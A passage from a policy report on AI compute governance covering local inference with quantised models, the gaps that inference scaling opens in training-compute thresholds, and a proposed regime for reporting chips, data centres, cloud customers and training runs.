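The table shows how many 80 GB chips, such as H100s, the weights of a model with one trillion parameters would fill.

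| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 25 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 7 |

At Epoch AI's figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter, the 4-bit weights take up 540 GB. They still fit on seven chips, but leave only 20 GB for the cache and the software. A server with eight chips leaves 100 GB. At 16 bits, the same model would need four such servers.

The cache grows with the length of the text. For a model of a common design with an 8-bit cache, Epoch AI estimates 6.6 GiB for a context of 8,000 tokens and 15 GiB for 20,000. (One GiB is about 1.07 GB.) Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 29.8 GiB of memory, of which the software takes about 2. With 8,000 tokens of context, the card can hold a 4-bit model of up to about 40 billion parameters. With 20,000 tokens, which some reasoning models use for an average answer, the limit falls to about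 25 billion. Engineers can shrink the cache, so these figures are not fixed.

### How much accuracy quantisation costs

Models lose very little quality when quantised to 8 bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that 8-bit methods kept accuracy high across its tests, and in *Log_bQuant* (2026) the 8-bit models nearly matched the 16-bit originals.

How well a model performs at 4 bits depends heavily on the quantisation method. Plain rounding to evenly spaced values reduced the models in *Log_bQuant* almost to random guessing. According to AI Central's *Agents Leave the Cloud*, Meta reports a loss of less than 1% for the 4-bit version of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model it released in August 2026. Meta chose and ran those tests itself, but that cannot explain such a large gap between the two results.

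The effect of quantisation also depends on the task. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) tested 3-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Scores on general tests usually changed little, while scores on reasoning tests fell more. The 4-bit version of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost more than four percentage points on AIME25, a school mathematics competition. A regulator who tested a quantised model only with general-knowledge questions could therefore overestimate how well it reasons.

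Larger models seem to tolerate quantisation better, probably because they have more redundant parameters. The evidence in *Towards Green AI* comes from models of up to about seven billion parameters, so it provides little direct evidence about models a hundred times larger. Small models deteriorate quickly below 4 bits. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2 across eight tests at 4 bits, 55.5 at 3 bits and 41.6 at 2 bits. Guessing would score about 35 on these tests.

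### Frontier capability on one machine

Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind, using data up to August 2025. The small models reached a given score 6 to 12 months after the best models did. The lag was shortest on a composite index of several tests, at 6.3 months, and longest in a ranking based on users' votes, at 12.4 months. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

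The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Over those two years, the score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. The model that scored 47, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, so the laptop reads much less from memory at each step. A volunteer reduced the model to 80.8 GB, or 2.3 bits per parameter on average, by storing most of the weights at about 2 bits and the most sensitive ones at 8.

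The score of 47 is for the full-precision version. The article estimates that ordinary 4-bit models lose one to three points and that this one loses somewhat more. Most of the improvement since 2024 would still remain.

Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from a larger model, needs less than 20 GB at 4 bits, down from more than 55 GB at full precision. It generates 233 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, using a small extra network that drafts several tokens at a time for the main model to check. Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* reports that anyone can download it for free.

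Much larger models also run on small machines, but slowly. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes software that runs a 1.5 TB model on a computer with 25 GB of memory. Most of the weights do not fit in memory, so the computer fetches them from slower storage. *HyPAIC* (2026) proposes a personal computer with high-bandwidth flash storage that could run trillion-parameter models fast enough for normal use, though it is still only a design.

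People who rely on local models describe a wider gap than tests show. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, says that a graphics card running Qwen paid for itself within three months at a small software company. But Ellis still does not trust the model to work unsupervised, because it can get stuck in loops or invent facts, especially when quantised to fit a consumer card. Local models do better on simple requests. A study quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026) used a million real questions, each needing only one reply, and found that the share local models could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025.

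Users with a whole server can get closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October.

### Use without a cluster or a cloud account

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without a large cluster or a cloud provider. A server with eight H100s has a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 126,000, which is 1% of the limit that triggers a licence under the American rule on rented computing power. Buying a gaming computer or laptop leaves only an ordinary retail record, and the MacBook chips that *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined were not under US export controls.

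European law also exempts free and open-source models from the usual technical documentation, including the record of computing resources, unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's design and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. A regulator may therefore have no compute record for a model that thousands of people run privately.

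Lowering compute thresholds far enough to cover small models would do more harm than good. In a study of more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the model size needed for a given test score fell about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated that several kinds of misuse, such as fraud and disinformation, need less compute than legitimate work such as predicting protein structures and transcribing phone calls. A limit low enough to stop the misuse would therefore stop much of the legitimate work.

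Older and slower chips also become more useful, because decode depends heavily on memory. When serving one user, Huawei's Ascend 950DT could generate tokens about 25% faster than the 910C despite its lower TPP, because it has higher memory bandwidth. Counting such chips in TPP or H100-equivalents can therefore understate how much inference they can do.

### More inference instead of more training

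A developer or user can also improve a finished model's answers by giving it more compute for each question. The model can reason at greater length before answering, or make many attempts from which the user picks the best. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give more than 99%. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when it is a program with good tests or a proof that a computer can check, but much harder when it is medical advice or a business plan. Repeated attempts tend to share mistakes, so real gains are often smaller than these figures, which assume independent attempts.

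A single gaming card running a model like Muse Glimmer at 233 tokens per second could generate 1,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each in about a day. That would take about 1.2×10^18 operations, roughly one eight-millionth of the European threshold for training compute. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* found that low-bit reasoning models write more tokens to reach an answer, which offsets some of the gain from quantisation.

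In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none attached any duty to inference. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the difference certainly varies by task. But even a much smaller reduction in training compute would put some models below a threshold without making them less capable for users willing to wait.

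A developer pays for training once, but pays for extra inference on every question. Replacing training with inference therefore suits a user with a few hard, valuable problems better than a company with millions of customers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance, since training and inference can partly replace each other.

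### How number formats change the counts

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, so it barely changes when a chip with circuits for a shorter format runs twice as fast on half the bits. BIS (2023) adopted TPP after companies complained that its earlier measure did not clearly define an "operation". The European Commission's count for training does not weight operations by bit length.

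The table shows the difference for an Nvidia B200, whose TPP is about 36,000. The last column assumes 40% utilisation.

| Format | Peak speed, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | B200s for 10^25 operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 36,000 | 1,430 |
| 8-bit | 4,500 | 36,000 | 710 |
| 4-bit | 9,000 | 36,000 | 360 |

A developer could therefore reach the European threshold with a quarter as many chips by training in 4 bits. In practice the saving would be smaller, because developers keep some steps at higher precision to prevent errors from building up.

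For a given model and dataset, the formula 6 × P × D gives the same total at any precision, so a developer cannot lower its count by choosing a shorter number format. Precision does matter to outsiders who estimate the total from chip-hours. The ceiling of 2×10^25 operations given earlier for 4,000 H100s rented for 60 days assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but the customer could perform twice as many operations at 8 bits. An estimate that assumes the wrong format can be off by more than the 30% margin of error the Commission allows developers.

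With some quantised models, the chip stores the weights in 4 bits and converts them back to 16 bits before doing the arithmetic. This saves memory and speeds up decoding, but the chip performs at least as many operations as it would for the unquantised model, at the same precision.

### What still needs a data centre

Serving a model to the public takes far more hardware than running it for one person. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis. If its models used 30 billion parameters per token on average, that would take 2.4×10^24 operations a day, or about 70,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. These chips would draw nearly 80 megawatts, based on OpenAI's ratio of power to chips. The real number of chips could be lower if Fireworks reuses stored results for repeated prompts, or higher if its chips spend much of their time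 waiting for memory. Either way, much of the use of these public weights takes place in buildings that a regulator can find.

Large hosts also have a cost advantage. In the earlier example, the Ascend chip could serve roughly 250 users before arithmetic became the limit, ignoring the memory needed for their caches. A home computer usually has one user and leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle, so it costs more per token in hardware and electricity.

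Memory limits how many AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can run at once. Epoch AI estimates that an agent with 20,000 tokens of context needs a cache of about 16 GB. The caches for 10,000 such agents would fill 2,000 chips with 80 GB of memory each, before counting the model's weights. More compact caches could reduce this several-fold, but agents tend to work with much longer contexts.

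Computing capacity for inference is already scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Records of chips and data centres can therefore still show which companies and countries can run AI on a large scale. Know-your-customer checks can also cover heavy users who rent that capacity, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out. But someone who needs only a few agents can run them on a machine at home, where no provider keeps a record.

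## What a reporting regime would need to record

No reasonable reporting system would cover someone who runs a small model at home. For larger users, companies usually already have the figures that regulators lack. Huawei knows how many Ascend chips it ships, a cloud provider in Johor knows how many chip-hours a customer used, and a developer knows how much compute went into reinforcement learning. But these companies often have no duty to report the figures, and nobody adds them together. A reporting regime would collect them in common units so that officials could compare records.

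### A treaty proposal to borrow from

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed designs for such records. It is a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would halt frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues fear that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and want to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to make it safe.

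The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer's government would submit the code, data and estimated compute in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve. Existing models could receive at most 10^23 operations of further training.

Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

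A reporting regime could use similar records without the ban. It could start at larger sizes, because a hidden cluster of 20 chips matters less when training is legal. The sizes suggested below are judgements about when a report is worth the burden of making it.

### Chips and transfers

Chip designers, foundries and packaging firms would report their production every quarter, with each chip's type, serial number, speed and memory. Anyone holding more than 100 H100-equivalents would report what they have and where it is. These duties would apply to chips from any designer, including the Ascends, TPUs and Trainiums that are missing from sales and export records. A hundred H100s cost about $3 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues expect clusters below about 100 chips to be hard to find, so a lower limit would depend mostly on owners reporting honestly.

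The production and ownership reports would check each other. For each type of chip in a country:

U = M + I − X − D − H

The number of undeclared chips is the number made or imported, minus those exported, destroyed or declared by their owners. It includes small holdings and anything hidden. If this number grows faster than purchases by small buyers could explain, inspectors know which chips to look for. Under the proposed treaty, a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, so a false report of scrapping would not reduce the total.

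The buyer and seller would both report any transfer of eight or more chips, the number in an ordinary server, because small purchases can add up to a large cluster. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and approval for every transfer, but for lawful domestic trade, a report within 14 days afterwards should be enough. Exporters would report in advance and importers would confirm arrival, so that smuggling and resale create a mismatch between the two records. Inspectors could then check serial numbers or use location verification.

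A reporting regime would need to record chip arrivals, because export approvals don't show how many chips arrived. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

### Data centres and their customers

The operator of any site with more than a megawatt of AI hardware, enough for about 900 H100-equivalents, would report every quarter:

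- the chips' total throughput, memory capacity and memory bandwidth
- the site's power capacity and monthly electricity use
- other sites that share its workloads

Officials could compare these figures with the chip register and the electricity supplier's records. Memory matters for both inference and low-communication training. In such training, each group of chips usually holds a full copy of the model, so Barnett suggests that a memory limit on unmonitored clusters might be enough to deal with distributed training.

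The list of connected sites would help officials recognise a training run spread over several buildings. Scher and colleagues count separate groups of chips as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second or if the groups work on the same job. The second condition is more useful because low-communication training can use much slower links.

Cloud providers would report every month on any customer that had used more than 700,000 H100 chip-hours in the past year, about 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. They would name the customer's ultimate owner and anyone the customer was training a model for. Companies that use their own chips would file the same report on themselves. Ansari describes a similar proposal, in which providers track chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold without seeing the customer's code or data.

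A single office would have to add up the reports. In the earlier example of the company that split its work among three countries, the office would find that the total had passed the European threshold. The office could also check each provider's reports, because the chip-hours a provider bills cannot exceed its number of chips multiplied by the hours in the month.

### Training, inference and test results

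A developer would report a model if the developer's own work on it took more than 10^24 operations, or if the total, including work on any earlier model it was built on, exceeded 10^25. The developer would report before the main training run, at release and after every further 10^24 operations of post-training. Each report would list the operations used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately. It would also name the original model and any other company's model that supplied training data.

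Separate figures matter because there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run. The article also describes SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have treated a covered model as a new one if fine-tuning took more than 3×10^25 operations. A fixed threshold like this avoids a problem with the European one-third rule, which can apply to a small modification but not to a much larger one.

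To account for different number formats, Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using shorter numbers does not lower the total. Officials could check a developer's figure against its chip-hours, which limit how many operations it could have run.

Any company using more than 1,000 H100-equivalents for inference would report each quarter which models it ran, how many tokens they processed, and how much of the work was for its own research. Officials could then see whether a developer was using an unreleased model heavily to do AI research. They could compare the figures with power use, and also with the developer's training report, because generating attempts for reinforcement learning looks much like inference.

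Large developers would also report capability test results for their best models, including those below the compute thresholds. They would report at release and every six months afterwards, because post-training can change the results. The reports would state the number format and the compute allowed per answer. Outside evaluators would repeat some of the tests, and government laboratories could test open-weight models without the developer's help. These results would help regulators notice models that are unusually capable for their training compute because of better algorithms or distillation.

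### What existing rules and proposals record

The table compares four regimes on these records.

| Record | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US rule of November 2026 | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made and held | No | No | No general count | Monitored production; register of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Transfers | No | No | Monthly reports on American-owned buyers in five countries; licence applications for others | 14 days' notice and approval |
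| Data centres | No | No | Capacity above 12 million TPP for restricted companies, through licences | Location, chips and connections, with continuous monitoring |
| Customers | No | No | Suppliers keep records of data centres' customer checks | No customer register, but operators may have to declare workloads |
| Training | Compute documented above 10^23, with an open-source exemption; notice above 10^25 | Duties above 10^26, but no compute figure in the public notice | No | Advance report above 10^22; ban above 10^24, or 10^23 for existing models |
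| Large-scale inference | No | No | Capacity counts towards the licence limit, but no usage report | Monitoring to distinguish it from training |
| Tests below the compute threshold | Not routine, but the Commission can designate a capable model | No | No | Evaluations of models between 10^22 and 10^24 |

The main federal proposals of 2026 would add audits and safety reports, but apparently no regular compute report. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, obtain outside audits and refrain from punishing whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. Most of the safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act. In PolicyRisk's summary, that bill's model reports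 would cover intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments and the involvement of outsiders.

Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Another House bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

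The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but does not mention compute reports. The clearest new federal duty to report compute is therefore the monthly export report, which covers only hardware going to five foreign countries. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review, so commenters can still propose regular reports on customers.

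### Triggers based on the developer

Under most current laws, a developer's duties depend on the compute used for a single model. A trigger based on the developer's total research spending or compute would still apply to a company like Anthropic, which has advanced the frontier with models built with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by setting tiers based on revenue and spending. Its "large" tier covers developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in qualifying spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Both tiers apply only to frontier developers, which the bill's text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, defines as companies that have trained or started training a model above 10^26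 operations. A company could therefore spend $10 billion and fall outside the bill if all its models stayed below that threshold.

Spending is a practical trigger for reporting because auditors already check company accounts. Revenue should not be an additional requirement, since a start-up might spend $1 billion of its investors' money and earn almost nothing. But the same sum buys different amounts of compute in different countries, and an efficient developer could train a leading model long before spending $1 billion. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, that sum buys about 7×10^26 operations, enough for seven runs at the American threshold.

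A regime that already adds up chip-hours could set its threshold in operations instead of dollars, for example by covering any company that uses more than 10^26 operations a year for AI research and training combined. That is about 70 million H100 chip-hours, or 8,000 H100s running all year. Dividing the work among more models would not change the total. Regulators would have to count affiliated companies together, as California does for revenue in the statute published by Counsel Stack.

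This trigger would also cover companies doing large amounts of low-risk work, such as weather forecasting. Their first reporting duty should therefore be light, perhaps a short description and a set of test results. The trigger would not cover a small developer that builds one very capable model cheaply, so reports on individual models would still be necessary.

### Thresholds that can change

The law could include a schedule for lowering a threshold as algorithms improve. Companies could plan for it, but an error in the assumed rate would compound. After three years, a threshold of 10^25 would fall to 3.7×10^23 if the law assumed a threefold efficiency gain each year, and to 4.6×10^22 if it assumed a sixfold gain. The lower figure is an eighth of the higher one, and both rates are within the range of published estimates.

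The alternative is to let officials decide. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act provides for updates but has no automatic formula. Under the proposed treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, which is much faster than passing a new law. But the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

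Capability tests would give officials better evidence for setting the compute threshold and designating individual models. Each year, they could test a sample of models below the threshold alongside those above it. If a model below the threshold performed as well as a typical model above it, they would lower the threshold or designate that model individually. They could also raise the threshold if most of the models above it proved harmless, though good results on known tests are weaker evidence of safety than bad results are of danger.

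Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Compute would therefore remain the first filter, and tests of the trained model could then determine which duties apply.

### Checks that do not rely on self-reports

Electricity use limits how much computing a site could have done. At the ratio of power to chips in OpenAI's 2025 figures, an H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1.1 kilowatts. A run of 10^25 operations takes 3,250 H100s for 90 days, or 2,160 hours:

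3,250 × 1.1 kW × 2,160 hours ≈ 7.7 million kilowatt-hours

An H100 site that used one million kilowatt-hours could not have completed the run, even at peak speed with 8-bit numbers. A site that used eight million might have, but the electricity might instead have gone to answering customers' questions. Smaller runs are much harder to notice. BLOOM, an early open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari, which is an average of 150 kilowatts.

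Satellite images and intelligence work best for finding large sites. Scher and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. So intelligence services could probably find the 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run at the American threshold if they were all at one site, but perhaps not the 3,250 needed at the European threshold.

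Under the treaty, inspectors could check what outsiders can't see by installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and repeating parts of declared jobs. For a training run, they might start from one saved version of the model, run the declared code on the declared data for a short time, and compare the result with the next saved version. A match would support the developer's account of that run. To find undeclared runs, inspectors would also have to account for the site's remaining chip-hours.

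Such monitoring has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. The treaty's special inspections of suspected sites have a serious weakness, however, because either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. A government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council agreed unanimously, and those two countries would be its first members.

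Chips could eventually keep their own records. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power. But Ansari considers these the weakest option against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them to find faults and because software can access them. Secure counters could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

Whistleblowers can reveal what meters don't record, such as a project's purpose or a second set of accounts. The treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and their families, cancel secrecy agreements that prevented them from reporting violations, and offer them asylum. A large project has many potential witnesses. DeepSeek's paper on V3 lists 199 authors, and if each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^199, or about 86%. In practice,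 their decisions would not be independent because the same threats can silence a whole team, so protection and a safe way to report matter more than the number of witnesses.

### One developer under several regimes

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen downloads an open-weight model that took 9×10^24 operations to train. It continues training the model in China on about 1,350 Ascend 910Cs for 90 days, at 30% utilisation. It then rents 1,500 H100s in Malaysia for another 90 days of reinforcement learning and offers the finished model in Europe. The table shows what each regime would record.

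| Stage | Operations | EU AI Act | US rule | Proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original open-weight model | 9×10^24 | Possibly nothing, because of the open-source exemption | Nothing | No new training report |
| Further training in Shenzhen | 2.5×10^24 | The developer's own figure | Nothing | Chips in the register; training above the limit |
| Reinforcement learning in Malaysia | 4.6×10^24 | The developer's own figure | Capacity and the customer's parent, in a licence application | Chips in the register; training above the limit |

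The developer adds 7.1×10^24 operations, or 79% of the original training compute. That makes the developer a provider under the European one-third rule. If the European Commission counts the original training together with the changes, the total of 1.6×10^25 also passes the systemic-risk threshold. But the Commission would depend on the developer's figures for both stages of its work. California would receive nothing, because the total is less than a fifth of its 10^26 threshold.

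The American rule applies to the rented chips because their capacity is almost twice the limit of 12 million TPP. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers more than the direct customer, so BIS could learn who was behind the rental even if a Singapore company had signed the contract. BIS would not learn how many operations the developer performed. WilmerHale notes that the rule covers only chips subject to US export regulations, so the reports would omit the work on Ascends.

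The treaty would forbid both of the developer's stages, which together use about 70 times the treaty's compute limit for existing models. This holds only if China and Malaysia both join the treaty and declare their clusters.

Under this reporting regime, the Malaysian provider would report about 3.2 million chip-hours under the developer's name. China would report the Ascend chips if it took part, and the developer would report the original model and both stages of its own work. If China stayed out, foreign officials could still independently confirm about 65% of the computing the developer added. They could also test the finished model, and might learn more from that than from the missing chip-hours.

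### Cost, secrecy and state power

Small firms would spend little on reporting under this design, because the owner of a few servers would report only purchases and sales. Medium-sized cloud companies would have more to do, especially in tracing who owns the companies they serve. Their billing systems already record most of the other information, so governments could reduce the cost by accepting one standard electronic file instead of asking for the same data in several forms.

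Reports of chip-hours and owners' names would reveal much less private information than prompts or training data, which regulators would not need for these records. The proposed treaty is far more intrusive, since its staff could examine all the code and data for runs above 10^22 operations, including any medical or banking records in the data. The treaty would require supervised access and a log of who had seen what, but inspectors would still know what they had read.

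Trade secrets are a stronger objection for the same reason. American and Chinese developers would each be showing their training code to inspectors from the other country. A compute report is less sensitive, though it can still reveal a company's plans. The FRONTIER Act has a reasonable model for audit reports, in which the company publishes a redacted version and gives the government the full one. A compute authority could similarly publish national totals and keep individual entries confidential.

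A complete register would also give the state considerable power, which officials could use to favour a national champion or pressure a company that had criticised them. The treaty goes further by allowing devices that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, control of superintelligence might end up with one to ten people. That comparison is persuasive to readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it does not justify every power in the treaty, and a reporting regime does not need remote switches. An office separate from the ministries that fund or buy AI could hold the register, and courts could review its demands for information.

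States that refuse to take part are the hardest problem. The treaty would deny them chips and chipmaking equipment, which would put pressure on countries that import both. It would work less well against a country with its own supply, and China's is growing. Barnett thinks a few states outside the system might be manageable, but warns that governments could stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. A ban could fail if enough chips remained outside it. Reporting depends less on full participation, because cloud and transfer records from participating countries stay useful even when others keep theirs secret.

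Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty, and suggest building up to it with transparency measures. The United States and China could start by exchanging lists of their sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Each could check much of the other's list with its own satellites, so neither would have to admit inspectors or reveal what it was training.
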